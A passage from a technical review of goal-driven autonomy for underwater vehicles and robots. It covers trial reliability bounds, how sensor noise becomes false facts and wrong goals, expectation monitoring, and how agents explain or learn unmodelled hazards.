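| All simulated trials | 25 | 11% |
| All trials in the water | 6 | 39% |
| Trials in the water that required a retreat | 3 | 63% |
| Number needed for a 1% bound | 299 | 1% |

The 63% bound applies to retreating from hostile pings, the behaviour that matters most for the vehicle's survival. An agent that ignored hostile pings half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of retreating correctly in all three trials. The same bound applies to unnecessary retreats, because only three of the in-water trials were neutral.

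Adding the simulated trials to the others, for 31 successes and a bound of about 9%, would assume that the agent fails equally often in simulation and in the water, which is what the trials in the water were supposed to test. Even within the simulation, the bound for retreats is higher than 11%, because only some of the 25 trials were hostile. If about half were, it would be a little over 20%.

To reach a 1% bound on the failure rate at sea, a team would need about 300 trials without a failure, which would take 75 days at four trials a day. If one trial failed, the total would rise to 473 trials. A 1% failure rate might still be too high for a vehicle that has to carry out hundreds of missions.

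#### The assumptions behind the bounds

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that they sample the conditions the vehicle will later meet. Neither assumption fits the Iver2 trials well.

The agent follows a written rule and applies it the same way whenever it receives the same facts, so six trials with nearly the same facts are closer to one test repeated six times than to six independent tests. The vessel's route, the AUV's depth, the timing of the encounter and the small disturbances of the water did vary. The trials therefore provide evidence of how well the agent tolerates those variations, but much less evidence about anything that stayed the same.

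An engineer can see from reading the rule that a hostile vessel leads to a retreat, without 299 trials to confirm it, so the bounds are arguably too pessimistic about the rule itself. The uncertainty lies in the rest of the system. Reading the rule doesn't show whether the fact arrives, whether it is true, whether the planner finishes in time, or whether the vehicle reaches the safe point, and the trials tested some of these only lightly.

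The conditions matter even more. Imagine that an agent completes 299 clean trials in calm water, and that one in ten of its later missions takes place in rough water. The trials limit the failure rate in calm water to 1%, but in rough water the agent might fail every time. The overall failure rate could then be as high as

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%.

More trials in calm water could never bring this limit below 10%, but a few in rough water might reveal the problem. Untested conditions for the Iver2 include real pings, rough water, long missions, faulty hardware and a second vessel. A team that can run 20 more trials would learn more by spreading them over these conditions than by repeating the original scenario.

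Aha writes that the team collected data from six trials, which leaves open whether the vehicle made other runs. Teams often discard a run because of a loose cable or a lost radio link, and this may be reasonable when they are testing a goal reasoner. But an estimate of the whole vehicle's reliability would have to include those runs.

### Laboratory robots and a factory competition

Goal reasoning is easier to test on hardware with land robots, because people can watch and stop them. *Goal Lifecycle Networks For Robotics* describes a model that follows each goal from formulation to completion, including the details of execution. The software translates plans with timed actions into a form that robots can carry out step by step. In one demonstration, a two-armed robot sorted items into baskets, and in another, a team of quadrotors (small aircraft with four propellers) surveyed a region. A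 third demonstration, on disaster relief, was done in simulation.

These proofs of concept are evidence that the same way of managing goals can work with robot arms and aircraft, which differ greatly in motion and timing. They weren't designed to measure how often a robot adopts a bad goal. A sorting robot that adopts one leaves an item in the wrong basket, so success at sorting is weak evidence of how a robot would perform in tasks where one bad goal could destroy it.

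The RoboCup Logistics League is a harder test. Teams of mobile robots assemble products in a small model factory, and new orders arrive during the game. A team can't fulfil every order, so it has to choose, and a robot from the other team may be using something it needs. Wilson and Aha describe the CLIPS Executive, the program that won the 2019 championship, as a variant of the goal lifecycle in which each robot selects one goal at a time from a tree of possible goals. The team's robots share partial models of the world, and they lock a resource before using it so that two robots don't pursue conflicting goals.

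A competition has an advantage over a demonstration in the team's own laboratory because the team doesn't control the orders or the opponent and can't quietly repeat a bad run. But a championship only ranks the teams, so the winner may fail often as long as its rivals fail more. A model factory is also far more orderly than the sea, with a known layout and a limited range of products. The victory does show that goal reasoning can keep several real robots productive when there is more work than they can finish.

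MIDCA, the architecture behind the Gray's Reef agent, has taken longer to reach hardware. In 2014, Cox wrote in *Goal-Driven Autonomy and Robust Architecture for Long-Duration Missions* that his project's long-term aim was goal-driven autonomy "on an actual physical platform". His team had acquired three Baxter robots for this purpose, each with two arms and a humanoid upper body. The results he reported that year came from a simulation in which an agent built houses from toy blocks while an arsonist set fire to them.

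At each of 1,000 steps, the arsonist had a 40% chance of starting a fire until the agent caught him. One version of the agent pursued only the goals its user supplied, and the fires spread unchecked. Another had learned to associate a burning block with the goal of extinguishing it, and spent much of its time putting out fires. A third used a stored explanation, that an arsonist causes fires, to set itself the goal of catching him, and it completed the most houses.

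The experiment illustrates why an agent should look for causes, but it left out the hard part of doing so on a robot. The simulator identified the burning blocks for the agent, whereas a Baxter would have to recognise a fire from camera images. The agent's stock of explanations also already included an arsonist. Aha cites later MIDCA work from 2016 as an example of goal reasoning applied to robotics tasks, and adds that such agents had rarely controlled underwater vehicles.

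### Agents not yet fielded

Other groups have aimed to use their agents on real AUVs but have reported results only from simulation. Oxenham and Green used MIDCA to manage the power consumption of an AUV's onboard processor during long missions. When Aha described their work in 2018, they had tested it in simulation and planned to test it in the water. Oxenham later co-authored GRAVITAS, an agent that checks whether goals conflict. Wilson and Aha list it among the agents that control simulated AUVs.

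In a paper that first appeared in November 2021, Kondrakunta and colleagues on the Gray's Reef team wrote that they had "yet to deploy platforms with GDA in field trials". The team regularly deployed underwater gliders and robotic fish, but with ordinary control software. It still had to validate the agent and put it aboard an AUV.

Simulation remains common in newer research. Rizzo and colleagues, including Aha of NRL, tested their 2026 version of the goal lifecycle on a two-dimensional grid. Their rescue boat moves one cell at a time and detects a survivor only when both occupy the same cell. This simulation is enough to compare methods of formulating goals, but it leaves out almost every layer of processing between a sensor and a symbolic fact.

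### DINOS-R on the AUV Sentry

Sentry, a deep-sea survey vehicle, has made more than 700 dives. Its established mission software, MC, follows a list of commands that experts prepare before the dive. *Deployment and Development of a Cognitive Teleoreactive Framework for Deep Sea Autonomy* (Thierauf, 2025) introduces a replacement, DINOS-R, and explains the need for it with a case that would suit a GDA agent well. Sentry's instruments might detect the plume of a hydrothermal vent while the vehicle is ahead of schedule, but MC has no way to calculate that there is a spare hour to descend and investigate.

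DINOS-R has several of the parts that such a decision would require. It stores the conditions and effects of each behaviour and keeps a database of facts that it treats as true. Some of these facts are observed and others are inferred. For example, the system infers that the vehicle has reached a place when it has finished travelling there. A mismatch between observed and inferred facts signals a possible problem, much like a discrepancy in GDA. The system also monitors limits such as maximum depth and forbidden zones, and can interrupt a behaviour to protect the vehicle.

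#### What happened on dive 768

The team first ran DINOS-R in a physics simulation alongside real Sentry dives that MC controlled, and compared the simulated behaviour with the real one. DINOS-R then controlled Sentry itself on dive 768 in March 2025. The operators gave it a goal with two parts, which in simplified form was

did_survey(zone_a) ∧ at_depth(surface).

The symbol ∧ means "and", so by the end of the mission the vehicle should have surveyed the zone and returned to the surface. The system's planner generated the steps itself: descend, calibrate the instruments, follow a set of survey lines and ascend. It also computed lines that would cover the whole zone.

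Before the vehicle entered the water, the operators replaced the computed survey lines with a path from an earlier dive, for predictability and safety. They also switched to a plan without the magnetometer calibration. These changes showed that people could override the planner, which was one of the aims. Because of the replaced path, the dive did not test whether Sentry could safely follow a route that DINOS-R had generated.

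About 30 minutes before the survey was due to end, the operators sent an acoustic command that changed the goal to being ready for recovery. They deliberately didn't use DINOS-R's special abort behaviour. The system made a new plan to drop its weights, turn its thrusters and wait for the ship, and the recovery went normally.

On this dive, people retasked DINOS-R by choosing its goals, and the system then planned the steps. Thierauf writes that the system prioritizes the user's instructions by default and "will switch to self-directed behavior when needed", but describes this as part of the design, and no such switch happened on the dive. The hydrothermal plume remained an example of what the software might eventually allow.

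The dive exposed a problem below the level of goals. The team had rewritten some central behaviours, which led to errors in coordinate frames, the reference systems software uses to express positions and directions. Thierauf considers these errors irrelevant to the architecture, and they didn't prevent the survey. But they matter for the safety of a complete vehicle, because a coordinate error can send it to the wrong place even when its goal and plan are correct. With n = 1, the formula for a clean record gives an upper bound of 95% on the failure rate, so the dive is best read as a demonstration that the software can work.

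#### Retasking and choosing elsewhere

*NemeSys* (2025) presents another AUV that accepts new instructions during a mission, in this case from a remote operator through magnetoelectric signals. Its digital twin, a simulated copy of the vehicle, switched between behaviours in less than 50 milliseconds. As with the Iver2, the tests in water supported different claims from the simulation. Trials in a tank and in open water confirmed that the real vehicle was stable and could carry out missions.

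In March 2015, engineers from MIT and other institutions tested a planner on an underwater glider off western Australia. According to Marine Technology News' *A New Age for Underwater Autonomy*, the planner could decide which places to explore and in what order within a given time. If an unforeseen event prevented the glider from completing a task, the planner could drop the task, or reconfigure the hardware to recover from a failure. Its designers did not present it as a goal-driven autonomy agent, but dropping a task is one of the operations on goals in Cox's formal model.

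## How sensor error becomes a wrong goal

A working AUV would have to derive the fact "active ping" from sound, which the Iver2 did not have to do in its trials. If the vehicle derives a false fact, it can adopt a goal it doesn't need. It can also keep pursuing a goal it should have dropped because it missed a true one.

### A false ping and a hidden fault

Suppose the AUV's underwater microphone picks up a burst of clicks from marine animals, and the classifier labels it "active ping". The agent then records a discrepancy, attributes it to a hostile vessel, and leaves the survey for the safe point, just as it would after a real ping. The later steps don't examine the sound again, so they can't correct the mistake.

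The explanation step can attribute a discrepancy to the classifier only if a designer has included classifier errors in the event model. The discrepancy alone also gives little indication of its cause. Muñoz-Avila, Dannenhauer and Reifsnyder (2019), in *Is Everything Going According to Plan?*, describe a vehicle that carries out a move action but stays where it is. It may be stuck in mud or have a mechanical failure. A frozen position sensor would give the same reading even if the vehicle had moved. Backing up makes sense if the vehicle is stuck in mud, but it would not help if the drive is broken and could be dangerous if the vehicle is not where the sensor reports.

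In the reverse case, the agent misses a real problem, even though every sensor may be working. For example, an AUV might be expected to survey at 1.5 metres per second, with a tolerance of 0.4. If weed wraps around the propeller and slows the vehicle to 1.2, the speed reading is correct and within tolerance, so the agent records no discrepancy and never looks for an explanation. A survey planned for four hours would then take five. The agent would detect the problem only when another quantity, such as battery charge, left its expected range.

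### From a number to a fact

The false ping arose when the classifier converted a continuous signal into a symbol. Benoit and Foulloy (1991), in *Symbolic sensors*, proposed sensors that output symbols directly and use a learning process to adapt the interpretation to the measurement's context. In their example, the same temperature may count as warm in one setting and cold in another.

A fixed threshold has no such flexibility. Suppose an AUV travels at a depth of 0.75 metres, and its software asserts "at the surface" whenever it measures a depth of less than 0.5 metres. The depth sensor has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The true depth is 2.5 standard deviations from the threshold, so about 0.6% of readings fall on the wrong side. At one reading per second, the false fact appears about 89 times in four hours.

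Most of those readings would have passed a numerical check with a tolerance of 0.3 metres. But the Iver2 agent applied tolerances only to numbers and required facts to match exactly, so noise too small to fail a numerical check can still cause a discrepancy once software has turned the reading into a fact. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 metres would reduce the false facts to about one in 20 missions, but a vehicle that had drifted up to a depth of 0.4 metres, where a boat might hit it, would still count as submerged.

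Rules that infer further facts can make a sensor error worse. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues give a rule from a strategy game that a player controls a region if the player has units there and the opponent has none. An AUV might use a similar rule to infer that a region is clear because it has detected no vessel there. If its sonar misses a vessel, the planner may rely on the false conclusion that the region is clear.

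### How many false discrepancies to expect

An agent that checks ten quantities once a second for four hours makes

10 × 4 × 3,600 = 144,000 checks.

If the noise is Gaussian and each error is independent of the others, the expected number of false discrepancies is

144,000 × P(|Z| > k),

where Z is a standard normal variable and k is the tolerance in standard deviations. With k = 3, the agent records a false discrepancy about every 37 seconds. With k = 4, it records one every 26 minutes, and with k = 5, about one in every 12 missions.

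Widening the tolerance delays detection of real faults. If a fault suddenly shifts one quantity by a fixed amount, and each reading then has a probability p of falling outside the tolerance, detection takes 1/p seconds on average.

| Tolerance (standard deviations) | False discrepancies per mission | Average wait, shift of 3 | Average wait, shift of 2 | Average wait, shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
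| 3 | 389 | 2 seconds | 6 seconds | 44 seconds |
| 4 | 9 | 6 seconds | 44 seconds | 12 minutes |
| 5 | 0.08 | 44 seconds | 12 minutes | 8.8 hours |

The widest tolerance nearly eliminates false discrepancies, but the agent would probably miss the smallest fault for the whole mission. Even with a 12-minute delay, an AUV moving at 1.5 metres per second travels more than a kilometre before the agent notices the fault.

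#### Why real errors break the calculation

Real sensors rarely produce independent Gaussian errors. At the widest tolerance, one sensor with a constant bias of one standard deviation would cause about 0.46 false discrepancies per mission, more than five times as many as all ten sensors would cause without the bias.

Drift is a bias that grows over time. *Bounded Cost HTN Planning for Marine Autonomy* notes that an underwater glider has to surface periodically to find its position again. If its position estimate drifts by 10 metres an hour and the agent tolerates an error of 30 metres, drift alone will reach that limit in three hours. Drift can also hide a real deviation. If the vehicle is 40 metres off its path and the estimate is wrong by 40 metres in the opposite direction, the estimate will place the vehicle exactly on course.

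Dropouts can cause either kind of error. If a failed depth sensor reports zero, the agent may conclude that the vehicle has surfaced, and will reach the same conclusion at every check. If the software repeats the last good value instead, a vehicle meant to hold its depth will appear to hold it perfectly while it sinks.

Occasional glitches also undermine the figure of 0.08, which depends on the extreme tail of the Gaussian curve. If one reading in 10,000 is wildly wrong, the agent will record about 14 extra false discrepancies per mission, and no reasonable tolerance will prevent them.

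### Ranges that move with the plan

A fixed tolerance around a single predicted value works poorly for a vehicle that turns, dives and accelerates, because the prediction is uncertain. In 2014 Wilson, McMahon and Aha addressed this with a planner called PHOBOS, which predicts lower and upper bounds for continuous quantities such as speed. In *Expectations for agents with goal-driven autonomy*, Dannenhauer, Muñoz-Avila and Cox (2020) explain that these bounds avoid the false discrepancies that exact predictions of an AUV's complex motion produced.

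Muñoz-Avila and colleagues give the basic calculation for fuel. If the current level lies in the interval [l, u] and a journey of distance d uses f(d), the expected interval afterwards is

[l − f(d), u − f(d)].

The agent records a discrepancy if the gauge shows a value outside the new interval. This version moves the interval without widening it, which treats the planner's figure for fuel consumption as exact.

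*Monitoring GDA Agent's Expectations Generated from Durative Effects* allows the consumption rate itself to vary, so the interval grows with time. In its example, a rover starts with 10 units of fuel and uses between 0.9 and 1.1 units per time step. After t steps of driving, the expected range is

[10 − 1.1t, 10 − 0.9t].

After five steps, the range runs from 4.5 to 5.5. Suppose the rover has used fuel at the middle rate and has 5 units left when damage raises its consumption to 1.3. Its fuel level doesn't fall below the lower bound until three steps later. By then the rover has 1.1 units left, which is less than it needs for one more step. If the same damage had occurred at the start, the agent would have detected it after one step, with 8.7 units left.

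Resetting the interval around every new reading would solve this problem, because a drop of 1.3 in one step is outside the expected range. But the agent would then no longer account for earlier losses. A rover that always used 1.1 units per step would never trigger a discrepancy, even though it might run out before completing a plan based on the average rate. An agent could check both intervals, but this would require more checks and could produce more false discrepancies.

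The limits of any such range come from a model of normal behaviour. The Iver2 planner's ranges allowed for the noise of a calm sea, and designers would have to widen them for rough water. With the wider ranges, the agent will miss more faults in calm water unless it can tell the two conditions apart.

### Repeated evidence and degrees of belief

Waiting for several unusual readings before recording a discrepancy often works better than widening the tolerance. If the agent in the calculation waited for three readings in a row outside a tolerance of 3 standard deviations, it would record about 0.003 false discrepancies per mission and detect a shift of 3 standard deviations in an average of 14 seconds. With a single check at 5 standard deviations, it would record 0.08 false discrepancies per mission and take 44 seconds to detect the same shift.

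Averaging makes small shifts easier to detect. The mean of 25 independent readings has one fifth of the noise of a single reading, so a shift of 1 standard deviation of a single reading equals 5 standard deviations of the mean. An agent that checked these means against a tolerance of that size would usually notice the shift in about a minute, instead of 8.8 hours.

*Plan execution monitoring through detection of unmet expectations about action outcomes* applies a related idea to robots whose actions have uncertain results. Its monitoring system looks for statistically significant differences between the model and the world, and identifies the situations in which they occur. A robot could learn this way that its motion model fails on one type of ground but is reliable elsewhere.

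All these methods depend on the errors being at least partly independent. If a cloud of bubbles disturbs a sonar for ten seconds, three bad readings in a row amount to one piece of evidence. Averaging readings from a biased sensor reduces the noise but leaves the bias. Some systems also discard readings that look implausible, which is risky because those readings may be correct. One lunar lander's software rejected a correct altitude measurement this way.

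#### Keeping several possibilities open

The Iver2 agent worked from a single description of the world. Planning researchers also use "belief state" to mean the set of all states that fit the observations so far. Some planners assign a probability to each of these states, and others look for a plan that will succeed in all of them. An agent that plans this way can treat a ping as evidence of a hostile vessel without adding the vessel to its list of facts.

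As a hypothetical example, suppose that a hostile vessel is within range during one in every 1,000 listening periods. The classifier reports a ping in 95% of the periods with such a vessel, and falsely in 1% of the others. After one report, the probability that the vessel is there is

(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 8.7%.

After the first report, the probability that the vessel is hostile is only 8.7%, so an agent that recorded "hostile vessel" as a fact at that point would be treating an unlikely claim as certain. A second report in the next period would raise the probability to about 90%, assuming that the vessel stays in range and that errors in the two reports are independent.

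Retreating might still be right. If losing the vehicle is 20 times as bad as interrupting the survey, and retreating would save it, retreating is worthwhile at any probability of loss above 5%. The designer of a rule-based agent makes this trade-off implicitly when writing the rule. Explicit probabilities let the agent compare retreating with a less disruptive option, such as listening for one more period.

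Some of these figures are hard to obtain. A team can measure how often the classifier mistakes animals for pings, at least in waters it has visited, but may have almost no data on how often hostile vessels appear. The computation also grows quickly with the number of facts.

### Which facts should the agent check?

The number of false discrepancies also depends on how many quantities the agent checks. If only four of the ten mattered to the plan, checking only those four would reduce the false discrepancies at 4 standard deviations from about nine to fewer than four. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues classify expectations by what they include. The table shows their five main types for a rover that has to drive to several beacons and switch them on.

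| Expectation | What the agent checks | Example | What it misses or flags needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Effects of the last action and conditions for the next | The beacon just switched on is lit, and there is fuel for the next drive | Misses an earlier beacon that has since gone out |
| State | The whole predicted state | Every beacon, the fuel level and the ground all match the prediction | Flags mud that is nowhere near the route |
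| Informed | The accumulated effects of the agent's own actions | All the beacons switched on so far are still lit | Misses the loss of a supply that no action has used yet |
| Regression | Everything the rest of the plan needs | There is enough fuel for the remaining drives | Misses damage that wastes fuel, until too little remains |
| Goldilocks | Informed and regression expectations together | Earlier beacons are still lit, and there is fuel for the rest | Flags some changes that don't affect the plan |

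The agent computes regression expectations backwards from the goal. If regᵢ is the set of facts needed after action aᵢ, then the set needed before it is

regᵢ₋₁ = (regᵢ − addᵢ) ∪ preᵢ,

where addᵢ contains the facts that the action makes true and preᵢ its preconditions. Suppose that beacon 1 is lit, and the remaining plan is to drive to beacon 2 and light it. Before the lighting action, the rover needs beacon 1 lit, its own position at beacon 2, and fuel for the beacon. Before the drive, it no longer needs to be at beacon 2, because the drive will take it there, but it does need fuel for driving. Removing any fact from this set would allow either the plan or the goal to fail.

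If actions can have more than one outcome, the agent may not know which facts it will need. In the version Muñoz-Avila and colleagues describe, a missing fact counts as a discrepancy only if the agent is at least 50% likely to need it. A rover could therefore lose something it has a 40% chance of needing, and the agent would carry on.

*Monitoring GDA Agent's Expectations Generated from Durative Effects* compares these types of expectations in 200 simulated trials. A rover had to light three beacons on a ten-by-ten grid. At each time step, it had a 2% chance of damage that increased its fuel consumption and could also drain the separate fuel for the beacons. After any discrepancy, each agent replanned for the same goal, so the agents differed only in which expectations they used.

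With informed expectations, the rover failed in 27% of trials, typically because it tried to light a beacon after losing the beacon fuel. None of the other agents failed. The agent with regression expectations used the most fuel, because it didn't notice the damage until the plan was no longer possible. The agent with Goldilocks expectations used the least. The result for immediate expectations is harder to interpret, because the study defines them as checking only preconditions but says their fuel use is low because they monitor effects.

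A sixth type, metacognitive expectations, applies to the agent's own reasoning. One such expectation is that every discrepancy will lead to an explanation. When one doesn't, the agent begins to diagnose its own model. This would help a self-driving car with a brake fault that its model can't explain, but not the AUV that detected a false ping, because that agent found an explanation straight away.

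### Choosing when to pay for sensing

Checking a fact may take time and power, and an underwater vehicle may have to interrupt its work to do it. Dannenhauer and colleagues treat each check as an action that uses resources and ask how an agent can reach its goals while using as few resources as possible on sensing. They prove that this problem is PSPACE-hard, so an efficient exact method for large problems probably does not exist. They therefore tested simple schedules for sensing.

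The tests used two simulated worlds. In Marsworld, the agent had to keep enough beacons, fires and flares active while some went out out of its view. In Blockscraft, it built a ten-block tower while other agents removed blocks. The agent could see its immediate surroundings without penalty, but checking anything else carried a one-unit penalty.

In one experiment, agents could not verify their goals before stopping. Agents that used immediate expectations failed to reach most of their goals because they stopped when they wrongly believed they had finished. Agents that used informed expectations reached all of their goals, and did less sensing than agents that checked everything they had seen.

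In another experiment, each agent checked whether it had achieved its goal when it believed it had finished, and kept working if it had not. All the agents eventually succeeded, so the experiment compared how much sensing they used. The table shows the average over 1,000 scenarios, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

| How often the agent checked its accumulated effects | Marsworld | Blockscraft |
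|---|---|---|
| After every action | 9.6% | 20.4% |
| Every 2 actions | 5.1% | 11.5% |
| Every 5 actions | 3.2% | 4.6% |
| Every 10 actions | 4.4% | 6.1% |
| Every 20 actions | 7.3% | 8.1% |
| Only when it believed it had finished | 15.1% | 13.3% |

Checking every five actions was most efficient in both worlds. An agent that checked less often was more likely to believe wrongly that it had finished, and it had to do extra verification. The best interval depends on how quickly the world changes, so there is no reason to expect five to be best for an AUV.

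In Marsworld, checking every five actions had the lowest average sensing cost, but the cost varied more than with checks after every action. The standard deviation was 4.5 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for constant checking. An operator with a fixed battery budget might accept a higher average in return for fewer runs with an unexpectedly high sensing cost.

Late discovery did little harm in these simulations because the agent could relight a beacon or replace a block, but a vehicle that discovers a leak five actions late may not be able to recover. A realistic schedule would check dangerous conditions more often than harmless ones. In the experiments, every check that used resources used the same amount. Dannenhauer and colleagues suggest varying that amount in future work, for example by making distant objects take more resources to sense.

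The simulated sensors were also always accurate. With a noisy sensor, the agent would have to decide how many times to look as well as when. If each look is wrong 10% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority vote of three is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If one persistent fault causes all the errors, the vote is still wrong 10% of the time, and the extra looks don't help. Surfacing for a position fix takes a glider time and energy, but the fix uses a different source of information, so it can reveal a drift that more readings from the same underwater instruments would miss.

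## Hazards missing from the agent's model

An agent with accurate sensors can still adopt a wrong goal if the cause of a discrepancy is missing from its event model. Detecting the discrepancy is easier than explaining it. The agent looks for a cause among the events it knows, and it may find one that fits even though something else happened.

### Searching a closed list of causes

In May 2005, NASA's Opportunity rover was crossing a dune on Mars when its operators noticed it was moving less than expected. They could not fully observe the ground around it, but they assumed it was stuck in loose soil and planned an escape. *DISCOVERHISTORY* (Molineaux, Kuter and Klenk, 2012) presents an algorithm that automates this kind of reasoning. The GDA agent on the Iver2 later used the algorithm for its explanation step.

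In DiscoverHistory, an explanation is a history of the mission so far, written

χ = (C, R)

where C is a set of occurrences (observations, the agent's own actions and outside events) and R is the order in which they took place. Every event in the model has preconditions and effects, and it happens as soon as its preconditions hold. Nothing in the model is random, so within the model only hidden facts can cause surprises.

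A discrepancy appears in this history as an inconsistency (p, o, o′). Occurrence o leaves the fact p false, the later occurrence o′ requires p to be true, and nothing between them changes it. The algorithm can repair an inconsistency in three ways:

- It can add an event between o and o′ that makes p true.
- It can remove an event that the agent had assumed, if one of that event's preconditions could have been false.
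- It can assume a different starting value for a fact that the agent cannot observe.

A repair may create new inconsistencies, so the algorithm continues until none remain. It looks for the history that needs the fewest changes.

Suppose a rover tries to drive from location L0 to L1 but then observes that it is still at L0. The model had predicted a movement event, so the algorithm considers removing it. In simplified form, that event requires that the rover was at L0 and that there was no pit there. The rover observed that it was at L0, so the first precondition held. But the agent cannot see pits, so it can assume that one was there from the start. This assumption makes the history consistent, and the agent plans to dig itself out.

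Now suppose the real cause is a failed wheel motor, and the event model contains no motor failures. The observations are the same, so the agent reaches the same conclusion and starts digging. In the simulated Mars that Molineaux and colleagues used for their tests, digging takes a lot of energy, and a rover that runs out of energy stops. The wrong explanation would therefore drain the battery of a rover that already cannot drive. If digging changes nothing, the agent can withdraw its assumption about the pit, but a motor failure is still not among the explanations it can consider.

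Even with a complete list, several histories may need equally few changes. The agent takes the first one it finds, so the search order could determine which goal it pursues if those histories lead to quite different goals.

### Hidden hazards and unmodelled ones

Molineaux and colleagues tested an agent with DiscoverHistory against a version that replanned after each surprise without explaining it. They used 25 random problems in each of two simulated worlds. In one, three rovers had to cross a grid with sand, wind and pits that they could not see. In the other, three satellites had to photograph eight targets despite supernovae, fuel leaks and faulty motors.

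The rovers with explanations reached 59 of 75 destinations (78.7%), compared with 49 (65.3%) for those without. The satellites completed 76.0% of their goals with explanations, compared with 52.5% without. As the researchers made hidden obstacles more common in the rover world, both agents did worse, but the advantage of explaining grew. When each kind of obstacle had a 30% chance of occurring at a location, the explaining agent achieved its goals 50% more often than the other.

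These are substantial gains, but the agent's event model included every hazard in the tests. It covered pits and their effects, though not their locations. The study therefore measures how well an agent deals with hidden hazards that are in its model, and provides no success rate for unmodelled ones. Even with every hazard modelled, the rovers missed about a fifth of their goals.

The agent also initially assumes that every fact it cannot observe is false (the closed-world assumption), so it treats the ground as safe until it gets stuck. Molineaux and colleagues defend this choice as practical, because a rover that assumed pits everywhere might never move. The assumption is reasonable when a first encounter with a hazard wastes some time and energy, but much harder to defend when the hazard destroys the vehicle.

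### When nothing on the list fits

Sometimes the search finds no consistent history. In the tests, the algorithm stopped after seven successive changes. The agent then discarded its history and started a new one, as if its latest observation were the first of the mission. This keeps the agent working but throws away the best evidence that something is missing from the model.

In 2013 Molineaux and Aha separated two kinds of surprise that the agent had been treating alike. Let X be the agent's expectations, O its observations and β its model of the environment. The agent's expectations are contradicted when

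X ∪ O ∪ β ⊨ ⊥,

which means that the three together imply a contradiction. But those expectations may rest on assumptions about hidden facts, such as the absence of a pit. If Θ is the set of possible assumptions and X(θ) contains the expectations that follow from a particular selection θ, the observations contradict the model itself only when

X(θ) ∪ O ∪ β ⊨ ⊥ for every θ ⊂ Θ.

The rover with the failed motor meets the first condition but not the second, because assuming a pit removes the contradiction. The formal test therefore does not detect that the rover's model is incomplete.

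Each cause or hidden fact that designers add to the model lets the agent explain more hazards correctly, but also gives it another way to misattribute a hazard they left out. An agent that knows only about pits will attribute every failure to move to a pit. If it also knows about mud, steep slopes and low batteries, it can identify more causes correctly, but it will less often find that no explanation fits, which would give it reason to doubt the model.

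### Learning the missing event

An agent could respond to a failed search by extending its event model instead of discarding its history. *Learning Unknown Event Models* (Molineaux and Aha, 2014) presents FoolMeTwice, an agent that does this. FoolMeTwice extends ARTUE, the agent from the navy simulation.

FoolMeTwice first estimates when the unknown event happened, which may have been well before its effects became visible. It then repeats the search, but can now patch an inconsistency instead of resolving it. A patch is a placeholder event whose only effect is to make the required fact true. Each ordinary repair carries a penalty of 1 and each patch a penalty of 10, and the agent accepts the history with the lowest total. It will therefore prefer a history with nine changes involving known events to one with a single unknown event. Familiar causes are usually more likely, but these penalties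 bias the agent against recognising an unmodelled hazard.

To find the conditions that trigger the event, the agent then compares the states in which each patch might have occurred with all the other states in its records. It searches for facts that hold in at least one of these candidate states for each patch and in none of the other states. For example, if a robot has repeatedly slowed down on entering mud, the learned event might have "the robot is at a muddy location" as its condition and a lower speed as its effect. If predictions based on the new event later prove false, the agent can abandon the event, with a penalty of 5, and learn again.

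Molineaux and Aha tested this in two simulated worlds, each with one event missing from the agent's model. In one, a robot crossed a grid of 36 cells, each with a 40% chance of containing mud that halved the robot's speed. In the other, satellites broke their lenses by photographing objects that were too bright, and each repair took ten times as long as turning to a new target. The agent's plans were significantly faster after a single training scenario. Within five scenarios, the agent had made more than 90% of the improvement that a complete model would allow.

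Both hazards were ideal for learning because they always had the same effect, occurred often, and did recoverable damage. FoolMeTwice updates its model only after a scenario ends, so it cannot protect a vehicle from an unfamiliar hazard that sinks it on the first encounter.

The search was also slow for a moving vehicle. Each search had a reported limit of 600 seconds, in which an AUV travelling at 1.5 metres per second would cover 900 metres. The agent cannot learn events that happen at random or have continuous conditions and effects, such as a slow leak or weed gradually building up on a propeller. It also cannot learn what other agents will decide to do, although Molineaux and Aha later extended DiscoverHistory itself to settings with several agents.

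Molineaux and Aha acknowledge two kinds of error. If the search runs out of time before it finds a valid explanation, FoolMeTwice will infer an event that doesn't exist. If an ambiguous observation fits a known event, the agent will accept the wrong explanation and miss the chance to learn.

### Surviving the first encounter

An agent may be able to respond safely to a surprise before it knows the cause. Bobrow, Brinn and colleagues describe such an agent in the 2013 workshop papers edited by Aha and two colleagues. The agent was meant to do something reasonable the first time a surprise occurred, and not to be surprised by the same thing again. Bobrow's group tested the idea with a simulated car whose model did not include ice.

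When the ordinary version of the car lost traction in a turn, it turned the wheel further, the normal correction for a car that is off its path, but on ice this led to a crash into a building. The other version detected that its controls were not having the expected effect, so it suspended the goal of following the route and prioritized regaining control and avoiding a crash. It steered in the direction the car was moving and braked, missed the turn, and stopped safely beyond the ice. It then planned a new route and added ice to its list of road hazards, so it drove around the next patch.

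The agent was right to respond safely before explaining the problem, because the car was sliding towards a building. But the designers' rules for regaining control still relied on an assumption about the cause. Bobrow and colleagues note that a car that fails to slow down may be on ice or may have broken brakes. Braking until control returns makes sense on ice but does nothing if the brakes have failed. A default response can avoid the need for an exact diagnosis, but it is safe only for the causes its designers considered.

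### Deciding whether a discrepancy is a problem

Many surprises need no response. In the same collection, Paisner, Maynord and colleagues, writing about the MIDCA architecture, distinguish problems from anomalies, not all of which deserve attention. For instance, an AUV clearing mines from a shipping lane may find a mine far outside the lane. The AUV did not expect this mine, but removing it would take time without making the lane safer. A mine inside the lane is a problem even if the AUV's orders covered only certain parts of the lane.

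An agent can make this distinction by checking whether the rest of the plan would still achieve the goal from the observed state, and whether the change threatens anything the agent must protect, such as the vehicle or the ships that will use the lane. An agent that does both checks before formulating a new goal will abandon fewer missions over harmless events.

When a hazard is missing from the agent's model, a test of whether it blocks an action or threatens a goal depends on that same incomplete model. Molineaux and Aha give the example of an AUV that encounters an underwater oil plume it has no model of. If none of the facts in its plan involve oil, the plume blocks no action and threatens no goal, so the AUV could classify it as harmless and carry on. Alternatively, an AUV might by default surface at once to report the plume, which could take hours. Even with such a test, designers have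 to choose which way the agent should err when it has no relevant knowledge.

### Remoras in the simulator and at sea

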